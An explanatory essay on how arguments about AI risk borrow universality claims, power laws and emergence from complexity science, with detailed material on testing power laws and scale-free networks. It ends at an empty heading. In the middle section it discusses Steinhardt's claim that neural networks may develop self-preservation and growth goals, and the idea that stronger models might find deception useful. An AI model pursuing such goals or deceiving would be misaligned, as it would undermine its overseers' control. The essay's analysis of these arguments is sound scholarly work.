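# Judging universality claims from complexity science in arguments about AI risk

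## What universality claims are and how AI risk arguments use them

Complexity science is the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as economies, ecosystems, cities and brains. Much of its appeal lies in patterns that seem to recur across physics, biology and the social sciences. The sizes of earthquakes and of personal fortunes, for instance, have distributions of a similar shape. A universality claim is a claim that systems made of different parts share the same quantitative pattern. Writers on AI risk often draw on the field by making an imported argument, in which they predict something about AI from a pattern established in another kind of system.

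### Power laws

The most common pattern is the power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For example, an imaginary country might have 1,000 towns of more than 50,000 people, 100 of more than 500,000 and 10 of more than 5 million, so that the count falls by a factor of ten each time the threshold rises tenfold. These counts lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies by the same factor. If the counts instead fell exponentially, by a factor of ten for every additional 450,000 people, the first two would still be 1,000 and 100, but the expected number of towns above 5 million would be about one hundred-millionth. People who worry about catastrophes care about the extremes, where two curves can differ enormously even if they match over the ordinary range.

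Real city sizes look more like the first case. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman contrasts them with human heights. The tallest adult on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. A logarithmic plot of the populations of some 2,700 American cities follows a straight line quite closely.

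The power is called the exponent. A power-law distribution has two exponents, and authors do not always distinguish them. If the probability density at x is p(x) = Cx^(−α), α is the density exponent. Adding up the density from x upwards gives a probability of exceeding x that is proportional to x^(−(α−1)), so the tail index is α − 1. In the imaginary country, the density exponent is 2 and the tail index is 1.

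### Two senses of universality

Physicists use "universality" in a strict sense. At a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetization, several measurable quantities follow power laws, and materials with quite different chemistry can share the same exponents. For magnets, the exponents depend on the number of dimensions, the range of the forces between atoms, the number of components in each atom's magnetic moment, and little else. Systems with the same exponents form a universality class. A method called the renormalization group explains why they share exponents, so physicists can predict a new material's class before measuring its exponents.

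In the loose sense, people call a curve universal because similar curves turn up in many fields, with no such theory behind the claim. Newman plots twelve data sets that other researchers had proposed as power laws, including the word counts in *Moby Dick*, calls to telephone customers, the diameters of moon craters and the intensity of wars. This variety has led many scientists to wonder whether a single mechanism produces them all. Newman reports the conventional wisdom that there are many mechanisms, with different ones applying to different cases. If that is right, a power law in the data on wars gives no reason to expect one in the data on AI accidents.

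The two senses are easy to confuse because "universality" covers several ideas even within physics. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, lists four: many systems show the same phenomenon; different phenomena have essentially the same mechanism; some details of a system do not affect whether it has the property; and some quantity depends on the parameters through the same mathematical function everywhere. He calls these related but not necessarily equivalent. A shared curve is an example of the fourth idea, but an imported argument usually requires the second, a shared mechanism.

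When details do not matter, a theory with the wrong details can fit the measurements, which McKenzie describes as a curse of universality. For example, statistical mechanics gives exactly the same relation between the pressure, volume and temperature of a thin gas whether its particles are treated as classical or quantum. So even where universality is best established, agreement between curves is poor evidence about what the parts are doing.

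Researchers dispute how common well-supported power laws are. Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter wrote that "most reported power laws lack statistical support and mechanistic backing". Miramontes, Li and Cocho (2012), in *Some Critical Support for Power Laws and their variations*, replied that this is only partly right, and pointed to Coulomb's law of electrostatic force and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Those power laws have excellent support but, as Miramontes, Li and Cocho acknowledge, they are not statistical distributions. Most of the loose claims are about distributions. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) offers a sensible rule that stronger claims for a law require stronger statistical evidence. Under this rule, claiming that the same exponent governs every system of a type requires stronger evidence than claiming that a power law describes some data better than a bell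 curve does.

### Emergence and self-organization

In *More Is Different*, the usual reference for emergence, the physicist Anderson (1972) argues against the idea that only the study of fundamental laws is fundamental science. His first example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen can leak through the base to the other side, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar pyramid that weighs twice as much, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Inversion was too slow to observe in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and it no longer makes sense to expect it in a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms. The sugar can therefore keep a lopsided shape permanently, while ammonia holds one only briefly, even though both obey the same quantum laws.

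Anderson concluded that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Physicists had all the laws needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it. Anderson was sure that wholes differ from their parts, but much less sure that they all differ in the same way. Near the end of the essay, he allows that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in the simplest physical cases and how it appears in the "truly complex cultural and biological ones". AI writers who cite the essay seldom mention this caveat.

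Emergence in this sense means that a whole has a property its parts lack, such as the shininess of a lump of gold, which a single gold atom doesn't have. McKenzie adopts this definition and warns that nobody has established whether other features people associate with emergence, such as suddenness or unpredictability, are necessary or sufficient for it. The density of water changes abruptly when it boils, although liquid and vapour do not differ in kind and water can also pass from one to the other without any abrupt change. Glass, by contrast, acquires its new properties gradually as it cools.

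The meaning of "emergence" has shifted in writing about AI. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two uses of "emergent". In the older use, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and training procedure. In the newer use, the word describes abilities that arise suddenly and unpredictably as language models get larger. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses "emergence" for qualitative change that comes from scale and "phase transition" when that change is sharp.

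Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, ask for more than either. For them, a system shows emergence when a new, shorter description of it becomes possible that still predicts its behaviour, as the equations of fluid flow predict how a river moves without tracking its molecules. They do not require the change to be sudden. A shift between these senses can go unnoticed in an argument. Neural networks almost trivially have emergent abilities in the older sense, but it does not follow that dangerous abilities will arrive without warning, because that is a claim about suddenness.

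Self-organization means that order arises from the interactions of the parts, with no outside agent imposing it. In McKenzie's example, a city has no bread policy, but the price of bread stays between four and five dollars because of what bakers and shoppers do. A crystal is self-organized because its atoms arrange themselves, whereas an optical lattice is not, because a physicist's lasers hold the atoms in place. Self-organized criticality, whose standard model is the sandpile, is the more specific idea that some slowly driven systems move by themselves to a state where disturbances of all sizes occur.

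Training a neural network resembles self-organization in that nobody sets the internal connections by hand, but the training data and the target come from outside. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a distinction between two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as fluids, complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. Results about sand and magnets concern systems of this kind. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, complex behaviour comes from structure that the system takes in from a complex environment, with each component changed individually. Krakauer and colleagues expect much less structure to arise on its own in knowledge-in systems.

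### How writers on AI risk borrow these ideas

The most developed borrowing from complexity science is in the work of Dan Hendrycks and his collaborators. In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) classes AI systems, and the societies that use them, as complex systems. He infers that they will behave in surprising ways, that studying their components in isolation will not be enough, and that interventions will often have unintended side effects. The textbook's chapter on complex systems includes emergence, feedback loops, power laws and self-organized criticality among the hallmarks of complexity. A review answer in the chapter's section *Introduction to Complex Systems* gives a bursting financial bubble as an example of self-organized criticality, which is a stronger claim than saying that prices fell suddenly after a long rise.

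Two earlier papers gave the warning about growth before the textbook did. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) says that machine learning systems frequently show properties of self-organizing systems, "such as spontaneously emergent capabilities". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) extends the warning to goals, arguing that loss of control becomes more likely if either capabilities or goals can appear unexpectedly as models become more competent.

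Some of the supporting rules come from John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 book of maxims about how systems go wrong. One maxim is that a large system made by expanding a small one does not behave like the small one. Applied to AI, this suggests that deception might be useless to a weak model but useful to a strong one, so good behavior in the weak model is little evidence of good behavior in the strong one. Another is that working large systems grow out of working small ones. Together, the two maxims imply that safety in small models is necessary but not sufficient for safety in large ones. This is plausible advice, but it rests on maxims rather than measurements.

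Universality claims also appear outside arguments about danger. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes perhaps the most explicit one of all, that "universal principles of emergence" govern neural networks much as they operate in physics, chemistry and biology. His best evidence is an experiment on neural networks by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen, who found that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights at random again. Havlík compares this with the sensitivity of weather models. The similarity is real, and it is stronger evidence than a list of shared adjectives, but many nonlinear systems amplify small differences without necessarily sharing an exponent or a mechanism.

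### The four claims inside an imported argument

However an imported argument is phrased, it contains four claims:

1. The pattern is real in the source field.
2. The pattern is general there, and does not come from a handful of chosen cases.
3. The AI system shares the cause of the pattern.
4. The predicted consequence follows from the pattern.

The argument needs all four to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable one. Most imported arguments state only one or two and leave the reader to supply the rest.

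Steinhardt's essay *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* is a good example because he states his case openly and raises the main objection himself. He argues that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like traffic, ecosystems, markets and firms. Straightforward attempts to control such systems lead to unintended consequences, he says, and the systems often develop goals of their own, commonly self-preservation and growth. He concludes that developers should expect similar trouble from neural networks. His argument is looser than a universality claim because it includes no curve or exponent, but it contains all four claims.

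The essay illustrates the pattern with a city that builds highways to relieve congestion, but the roads attract new drivers and congestion gets worse. In another example, a park brings in a predator to control an invasive species, and it eats the native animals too. Such things do happen, but the essay only sketches these examples, without data, and its contribution statement credits GPT-4 with producing them. This is no reason to think they are false, but anyone relying on the highway case would need to consult the traffic studies.

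The essay's claim is harder to accept as a generalization, because a list of failures can't be used to work out how often control fails when nobody has listed the successes. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that most of the examples describe a single attempt, whereas people who really want to control something try repeatedly and learn from the results. The same reader suspected that the claim was circular, since if "complex" partly means "hard to understand", then "complex systems are hard to control" is close to true by definition. Traffic supports the claim only in part. According to another review answer in Hendrycks's textbook, one can usually predict with confidence how busy a city's roads will be at a given hour, though not which cars will be on them. The examples still support something like "interventions in these systems often have side effects", which is a weaker claim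 than the essay's title.

On the question of a shared cause, Steinhardt concedes that drivers, firms and pathogens adapt in pursuit of their own ends and artificial neurons do not. He replies first that groups of neurons inside a network might come to act like agents, as he thinks a compulsion does in a human brain. This is a conjecture supported by another analogy. His second reply is that the network sits among users, companies and other AI systems that do adapt. This seems much stronger, because people who work around a chatbot's safeguards are adapting just as drivers do, but it shifts the question from whether the network resists control to whether the society around it does.

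The remaining question is whether the consequences would be serious, since some side effects, such as a jammed highway, involve no loss of control. To get from the claim that interventions often misfire to a serious danger, Steinhardt relies on emergent goals of self-preservation and growth. In biology, evolution explains those goals, since organisms that failed to preserve themselves left fewer descendants. He also extends them to bureaucracies and companies, but examples from ecosystems cannot show whether training a neural network exerts any comparable pressure. That depends on how training works. Steinhardt wrote that resistance to change and emergent goals were "not yet commonplace" in deep networks, but that he expected them to arise.

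Suppose a reader decides that the shared cause does not apply to the neural network itself. The analogy then gives no support to the conclusion that neural networks will resist control, though the conclusion may still be true. If the essay had raised this reader's estimate of some danger from 10 percent to 15 percent, the estimate should return to 10 percent, unless the reason the cause does not apply is itself evidence that AI is safe. Experiments on AI models and arguments about the incentives of the companies that build them need to be judged separately.

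### Arguments in both directions

People use imported arguments to lower estimates of AI risk as well as to raise them, and sometimes the same source field serves for both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow the idea of "normal accidents", that complex technologies will have accidents whatever their operators do. Hendrycks and Mazeika take from the same tradition of safety research a set of design principles which, they write, have enabled dozens of industries to run dangerous complex systems without catastrophes. Perrow's thesis makes AI accidents look inevitable, and the industrial record makes disaster look avoidable. These are compatible, since an accident need not become a catastrophe, and the *Overview* recommends concentrating on exactly that gap. It also gives a reason to doubt that the reassuring record carries over: engineers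 understand nuclear reactors fairly well and can buy highly reliable parts for them, and neither is true of deep learning. (Some writers appeal to complexity in order to justify precaution where no forecast is possible, which is a different use again.)

The reader who objected to Steinhardt's examples also argued for lower risk, on the grounds that the worst accidents in history killed several orders of magnitude fewer people than deliberate violence did. On this view, failures to control complex systems should worry people much less than conflict. This argument, too, is weakest in its assumption of a shared cause. The accidents on record involved things like dams, ships and chemical plants, none of which pursued goals. If an AI system caused harm while working toward a goal its developers never intended, the harm would be an accident to the developers but would look more like a conflict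 to everyone else, and it is unclear which death toll would be the right comparison. This objection defeats the argument for lower risk but doesn't show that AI accidents will be large.

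## Testing whether data follow a power law

An argument about AI risk that borrows a power law from complexity science depends on the original data following one. Since Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the 19th century, researchers have traditionally checked for a power law by plotting the frequency of each size on log-log axes and looking for a straight line, whose slope they take as the exponent.

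### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Many other distributions also give a nearly straight line over a limited range. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values above 15 from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential and a lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three plots looked roughly straight, partly because the number of values above a threshold can only fall as the threshold rises, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

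Fitting a line by regression is a weak test of whether data follow a power law. Researchers often report R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, as if it measured support for the law. In *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, Eduardo Altmann fits lines to the word frequencies of ten books and the English Wikipedia. R² was above 0.97 every time, yet a proper goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for all eleven texts.

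The slope can be badly wrong as well. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, fitting a line to an ordinary histogram gave 1.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. Regression on the cumulative counts gave a much closer estimate, 2.48, but a researcher can't tell from the output which of the two to believe.

### The standard procedure

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman proposed a replacement that has become standard. The journal version of their paper (2009) has more than 6,000 citations. The procedure estimates the exponent and the lower cutoff, checks whether a power law is a plausible fit, and then compares that fit with other curves.

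Few real quantities follow a power law all the way down, so the model covers only values above a lower cutoff, x_min. There the density is

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) · (x / x_min)^(−α)

For a given cutoff, the best estimate of α is the one that makes the observed values most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. The logarithm of that probability is n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i / x_min), where n is the number of values above the cutoff. Setting its derivative to zero gives

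α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

with a standard error of about (α − 1) / √n. These formulas are for continuous measurements. Counts, such as the number of links a node has, need a slightly different version.

To choose the cutoff, the procedure tries each candidate value, fits α above it, and measures how far the fitted curve is from the data. The measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|

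where S(x) is the fraction of the data (above the cutoff) that lies at or below x, and P(x) is the fraction the fitted curve predicts. The chosen cutoff is the one with the smallest D. If the cutoff is too low, the fit includes values that don't follow the law, and if it is too high, it throws away good data and the remainder is noisy. The choice can be very uncertain. For forest fires on US federal land, the procedure kept 521 of 203,785 fires, with an uncertainty on that 521 of several thousand. (The automatic choice can also be biased, which became an issue in the dispute over scale-free networks.)

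A power law can be fitted to any data set, so the next step is to test whether the fit is plausible. The computer generates a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it. It then fits each one from scratch, as it did the real data, and records its D. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets whose D is larger than that of the real data. If p is 0.1 or less, data from a true power law would rarely fit this badly, so the procedure rejects the power law. A high p-value therefore counts in favor of the power law, whereas most scientific papers treat a low p-value as support for their hypothesis.

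It isn't proof, though. With 100 values or fewer, the lognormal and exponential samples usually passed this test too. The last step therefore compares the power law directly with its rivals, each fitted above the same cutoff:

| Alternative | Density above the cutoff, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−λx) |
| Stretched exponential | x^(β−1) · e^(−λx^β) |
| Lognormal | (1/x) · e^(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) |
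| Power law with cut-off | x^(−α) · e^(−λx) |

The cut-off in the last row is a bend at the top of the range, where very large values become rarer than the power law predicts. It is unrelated to x_min.

The comparison uses the log likelihood ratio,

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)]

where p₁ is the power law and p₂ the alternative. If R is positive, the power law makes the data more probable. A small R could easily have the wrong sign by luck, so the procedure also calculates the chance of an R at least this far from zero if neither curve were really better:

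p = erfc( |R| / (s√(2n)) )

Here s is the standard deviation of the n individual terms in the sum, and erfc gives the probability of a large fluctuation under a bell curve. This time a small p-value means that the sign of R can be trusted. The power law with a cut-off needs a modified test because it includes the pure power law as a special case (λ = 0) and so can never fit worse.

Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that other researchers had proposed as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed included earthquake intensities, forest fires and links between websites. After comparing the power law with alternatives, they rated only one data set, the word counts in *Moby Dick*, as a good power law with no plausible rival, and only after dropping words used fewer than seven times. *Moby Dick* is also one of the ten books for which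 Altmann reports a rejection. They could rule out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads. For deaths in wars and in terrorist attacks, which matter most to people who study catastrophes, a power law was plausible but a lognormal was equally plausible.

Whether this matters depends on how the distribution is used. An engineer planning for overloads may only need to know that it has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are much more common than under an exponential. Both candidates have heavy tails. But someone who infers a mechanism from the power law, or extends the curve to events larger than any on record, needs the data to follow a power law specifically.

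### A worked example

Suppose ten accidents caused losses of 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 20, 26, 37, 64 and 180 million dollars, and the cutoff is 10 million. Dividing each loss by the cutoff and adding up the natural logarithms gives 8.79. The density exponent is then 1 + 10/8.79, or about 2.14, and its standard error is 1.14/√10, or about 0.36.

That error is large enough that the data can't show whether the mean loss is finite. A power law has a finite mean only if its density exponent is above 2. The mean loss is 30 million dollars if the exponent is 2.5 and about 80 million if it is 2.14. If it is 2 or below, the running average of the losses would keep climbing as ever larger accidents occurred. All of these exponents are well within the margin of error. If the exponent really were 2.14, it would take roughly 270 accidents to put the estimate two standard errors above 2. The estimate also depends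 heavily on the largest accident, and rises to 2.53 without it.

The fit looks excellent. The gap between curve and data is largest at 12 million dollars, where the curve predicts that 19 percent of losses are at or below that value, but three of the ten (30 percent) are. This gap, D, is about 0.11, and most samples of ten from a true power law would have a larger D.

But the alternative distributions also fit well. Against the exponential, R is 3.15, which means the power law makes these losses about 23 times as probable. But the p-value is about 0.16, so the data don't rule out an exponential by the usual threshold. (With ten values, the formula for p is only a rough guide.) Against the lognormal, R is within 0.001 of zero, because the best-fitting lognormal bends so little over this range that it is practically the same curve as the power law.

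### How a lognormal imitates a power law

On log-log axes, a lognormal's density has a slope that changes gradually. Its local exponent, the number a researcher would read off a short stretch of the curve, is

1 + (ln x − μ) / σ²

Each tenfold increase in x adds 2.3/σ² to this exponent. If σ is large, the curve bends so slowly that a short piece looks straight. The lognormal that Clauset and colleagues sampled had μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, so its local exponent rises from 1.6 at x = 15 to 2.2 at x = 150. The table compares this lognormal with a power law that has the same share of values above 150.

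| Threshold | Share of values above it, lognormal | Share of values above it, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 47 | 33% | 28% |
| 150 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.66% |
| 15,000 | 0.0014% | 0.053% |

Over the first factor of ten, the two curves differ by at most about six percentage points (near a value of 30), and the standard error of such a share in a sample of 100 is about five points. The power law predicts three times as many values above 1,500 as the other curve does, but under either curve a sample of 100 will probably contain none that large. Above 15,000, it predicts 38 times as many.

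### When the observations are not independent

The main objection to the procedure is that it also assumes the values are independent. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) separates the hypothesis that the values follow a power law from the hypothesis that each value is independent of the others. The artificial data sets satisfy both hypotheses, so a rejection could mean that either one is false. In complex systems, the values are nearly always dependent. Earthquakes trigger aftershocks, and grammar limits which word can follow which. AI accidents would probably be correlated too, because many products run on the same few models.

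To show that this matters, Gerlach and Altmann built a sequence of 100,000 values that follows a power law by construction, but in which most values are close to the one before. They tried a fresh draw from the whole distribution at only about one step in a hundred. The standard test rejected the power law almost every time. Because the values cluster, they contain far less information than 100,000 independent draws and deviate further from the power-law curve than the test allows.

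They correct for this by estimating how many independent observations the data are equivalent to. They find how far apart two values in the sequence must be before they are no more alike than they would be after shuffling, and divide the number of values by that distance. In the artificial sequence the distance was 407 steps, which leaves 245 effective observations. They then draw that many values from the data at random and run the usual test on them. The test now wrongly rejected the true law 5 percent of the time, as a test at the 5 percent level should.

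The correction also changed the test's results on real data. Gerlach and Altmann examined four well-known laws, not all of them power laws, that the ordinary test rejects. The corrected test did not reject three of them, though Gerlach and Altmann consider the result for word frequencies uncertain. It still rejected a power law for the number of links between the networks that make up the Internet.

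This is a good objection to confident rejections of power laws, but it doesn't support the laws themselves. Gerlach and Altmann estimate that the 59,555 Californian earthquakes in the data are worth only about 75 independent ones, and almost any law would pass a test on 75 observations. They also say that failing to reject a law never confirms it. Applying the correction requires knowing how the observations depend on each other, which is fairly clear for earthquakes in order of time but not for a network, whose nodes have no natural order. Gerlach and Altmann had to invent a way of walking through the Internet data to give the nodes an order. And if the correlations are long enough, the effective sample shrinks towards a single observation and no data could count against the law.

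A defender of the original procedure can reply that correlations do less harm to its final step, which compares models. They should affect the power law and the lognormal in roughly the same way, so the comparison may be fair even when a test of one model on its own is not. Altmann recommends comparing models for this reason, although he and Gerlach expect correlations to make those comparisons less certain too. Many data sets therefore move from "rejected" to "undecided" under the objection, and an argument borrowed from complexity science can't rest on an undecided pattern.

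### What a statistical law asserts

In his monograph, Altmann also examines what a claim like "city sizes follow a power law" means. He defines a statistical law as a simple function, with only a few parameters, that people have proposed for many observations in different settings. The function must also play an important role in some theory or model, but it doesn't have to be true.

In his view, such a law can't be falsified on its own, because people rarely specify which systems it covers or how far those systems may depart from it. Under one traditional law of city sizes, a country's second-largest city is half the size of its largest. Australia's two largest cities are about the same size, but researchers treat this as a peculiarity of Australia. Anyone can write an intelligible text that breaks the law of word frequencies, but nobody can build two masses that don't attract each other,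 so researchers make no such exceptions to Newton's law of gravity.

The wording of the law also leaves open what counts as one observation. A researcher can pick a distinct word at random and ask how often it occurs, or pick a word from the running text and ask where it ranks. In theory, the two versions of the power law are equivalent, and the exponent of one determines that of the other. In practice, rare words dominate the first version, while common words dominate the second. For *War and Peace*, the two methods gave 1.84 and 1.20 for what should have been the same exponent.

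The test result also depends on sample size. Almost any curve passes when there are few observations, but with enough data the test detects tiny deviations and rejects every simple law. Altmann concludes that researchers should ask how well a law describes the data compared with the alternatives, rather than whether it is true.

This seems right for someone summarizing data, but it makes the law less useful for prediction. If Australia doesn't count against the law of city sizes, then we can infer little from the law about the next country, and even less about a population of AI systems. Anyone who uses such a law in an argument about AI risk has to specify in advance which systems it covers and what observation would count against it.

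### Errors a reader can spot in a paper

Readers can spot several common faults without redoing any statistics. The easiest to spot is that the paper compares the power law with no alternative, or only with one that is easy to beat. Fitting better than a bell curve or an exponential shows little more than that the data have a heavy tail, and Clauset and colleagues could rule out the exponential for nearly all of their data sets. A comparison with the lognormal is much more informative.

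Another problem is a cutoff that the researchers set by eye or don't explain. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* and Newman's earlier survey share an author and eleven data sets, but *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) reports that their fits disagree, partly because the two studies chose their fitting ranges differently. Altmann found that changing the population threshold for cities could shift an exponent by about 0.2, much more than its stated error. A careful paper shows how its exponent changes with the cutoff.

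The number of points above the cutoff matters more than the size of the whole data set, which researchers tend to emphasize. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 points to estimate an exponent and about 1,000 to locate the cutoff reliably. Only four of the seventeen data sets that passed their test have at least 1,000 points above the cutoff. The data on wars have 70, and those on blackouts have 59.

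Finally, a reader can divide the largest value by the cutoff. Altmann cites a rule of thumb that the line should stay straight over at least two factors of ten, which means a ratio of 100 or more. Nine of the seventeen data sets fail this check. The tail of the data on bestselling books runs from 2.4 million copies to 19 million, less than one factor of ten, although it passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.66.

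## How common scale-free networks are

Since 1999, many researchers have claimed that most real networks are scale-free, whether their parts are proteins, people or computers. A network is a set of nodes joined by links, such as web pages joined by hyperlinks, and a node's degree is its number of links. In a scale-free network the degrees follow a power law, at least for large degrees. Researchers on both sides have tested the claim on large collections of real networks, and much of their disagreement comes from what they count as a power law.

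### Preferential attachment

In the older random network model of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, so most nodes have a degree close to the average and very large degrees practically never occur. Early maps of the web and the internet instead showed a few hubs with far more links than the other nodes.

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed an explanation. In their model a network grows one node at a time. Each new node brings m links, and the chance that a link goes to a given older node is proportional to that node's current degree. This rule is called preferential attachment.

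The power law follows from the rate at which nodes gain links. Once t nodes have joined, there are about mt links, and the degrees add up to 2mt because every link has two ends. A node with k links therefore gains new ones at a rate of m · k/(2mt), or k/(2t). At this rate, a node that joined at time s has about m√(t/s) links by time t. It has more than k links only if it joined before time t · m²/k², and a share m²/k² of all nodes did. The tail index is therefore 2 and the density exponent is 3. If attractiveness is a node's degree plus a constant δ, the density exponent becomes 3 + δ/m, so variants of the model can produce any exponent above 2.

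### Why hubs matter

If most networks were scale-free, two results about hubs would apply almost everywhere. Both depend on the second moment of the degrees, ⟨k²⟩, which is the average of the squared degree. Hubs sit at the end of many links, so a node reached by following a randomly chosen link to one of its ends has on average κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree.

In a simple epidemic model, infected nodes infect their neighbours at some rate, then recover and can be infected again. The disease persists only if the infection rate, relative to the recovery rate, is above about 1/κ, where κ is the second moment of the degree distribution divided by the mean degree. Random failures break the network into small pieces only after they remove a share 1 − 1/(κ − 1) of the nodes. When the density exponent is between 2 and 3, the mean degree levels off as the network grows, but the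 second moment keeps rising, and so does κ. The epidemic threshold therefore falls towards zero, and the share of nodes that must fail rises towards 100 percent.

The table gives a rough calculation for a density exponent of 2.5 and a smallest degree of 1, which makes the mean degree about 3. The last row is for a random network with the same mean degree.

| Nodes | Largest degree | κ | Epidemic threshold | Random failures needed to break it up |
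|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Random network, any of these sizes | under 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 67% |

The hubs are also a weakness. Random failures mostly hit nodes with one or two links, but an attacker can target the hubs first. On the same assumptions, removing the best-connected 6 percent of the nodes would break up the million-node network.

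People who borrow these results often leave out the conditions under which they hold. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, states that the links must be random apart from the degrees, that the epidemic result comes from an approximation, and that the result about failures concerns an infinitely large network. Real networks are finite, and their nodes often cluster.

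### Broido and Clauset's test

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) carried out the first broad test of the claim. They applied the fitting procedure described in the previous section to 928 data sets, about half of them biological, from an online index of research networks.

That procedure needs a single list of degrees, but many data sets contain several. Papers in a citation network, for example, have both incoming and outgoing links. Broido and Clauset therefore broke each data set down into simple graphs. A directed network gave three lists of degrees, for incoming links, outgoing links and the two combined. A network recorded at several dates gave one graph per date and another for all the dates together. A network of people and the clubs they belong to gave three graphs: the original, one joining people who share a club, and one joining clubs that share a member.

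They then discarded graphs that were too sparse or too dense to be plausibly scale-free. This removed about 80 percent of the 18,448 graphs and left 3,662, though most of the discarded graphs came from a handful of data sets. To keep the most complicated data sets from dominating the results, they graded whole data sets by how many of their graphs passed.

The grades are based on the different meanings researchers had given to "scale-free". The table gives the results of both the published paper and the preprint that appeared a year earlier.

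| Grade | Requirement | 2018 preprint | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | In at least half the graphs, no alternative curve beats the power law | 52% | 46% |
| Weakest | In at least half the graphs, the goodness-of-fit test does not reject the power law | 33% | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes above the cutoff | 24% | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with a density exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half the graphs | 11% | 10% |
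| Strongest | As Strong in at least 90% of graphs, and no alternative wins in at least 95% | 4% | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 43% | 49% |

The abstract of the preprint *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) reports that 52 percent of networks show the "weakest-possible" evidence, which confusingly refers to the Super-Weak grade. A network can receive that grade even if the power law fits badly, as long as the alternatives fit no better, and an inconclusive comparison counts as a pass.

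In the published results, a lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48 percent of data sets and worse in 12 percent, and the comparison was inconclusive for the rest. Even the exponential, which has no heavy tail, fitted better than the power law in 41 percent and worse in 33 percent. So some of these networks are far enough from a power law that they lack even a heavy tail.

The share of networks graded Strong also depends heavily on the requirement that the exponent lie between 2 and 3. In the preprint, dropping both this requirement and the comparison against a power law with a cut-off would have raised that share from 11 to 23 percent, and almost all of the increase came from dropping the exponent requirement. Someone has reason to require an exponent in that range when using the epidemic result, but not when asking only whether degrees follow a power law.

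Results differed widely between fields:

| Field (2019 paper) | Not Scale Free | Super-Weak | Weakest | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 63% | 33% | 19% | not stated | 6% |
| Social | 50% | 41% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Technological | 8% | 90% | 42% | 28% | 1% |

The biological networks with the strongest evidence were mostly metabolic. The technological networks graded Strong included about half of the maps of how the internet's constituent networks connect. The figures for social networks changed most between versions. The preprint put only 19 percent of them in the Not Scale Free category, while the published version put 50 percent there. Both versions used nearly the same number of data sets, which suggests that results for a single field are quite sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

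The overall percentages also depend on which networks the index includes. Networks of fungi and slime moulds make up 28 percent of the data sets, and all of them are Not Scale Free. They grow across a surface, where a node has little room for thousands of links, so few people would have expected them to have hubs. Excluding them raises the Super-Weak share from 46 to 65 percent, but the Strongest share only from 4 to 5 percent. "Scale-free networks are rare" still holds after this exclusion if it refers to the stricter grades, but the claim that half of networks show no evidence of scale-free structure no longer holds.

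Broido and Clauset also ran a check that involves no curve fitting. If most networks were scale-free with an exponent between 2 and 3, the ratio of the second moment to the mean should be much higher in large networks than in small ones. They found little sign of this, and networks with a few hundred nodes often had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. I find this more troubling for the theory than the 4 percent figure, because the results about epidemics and failures depend directly on this ratio growing with network size.

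### Barabási's objections

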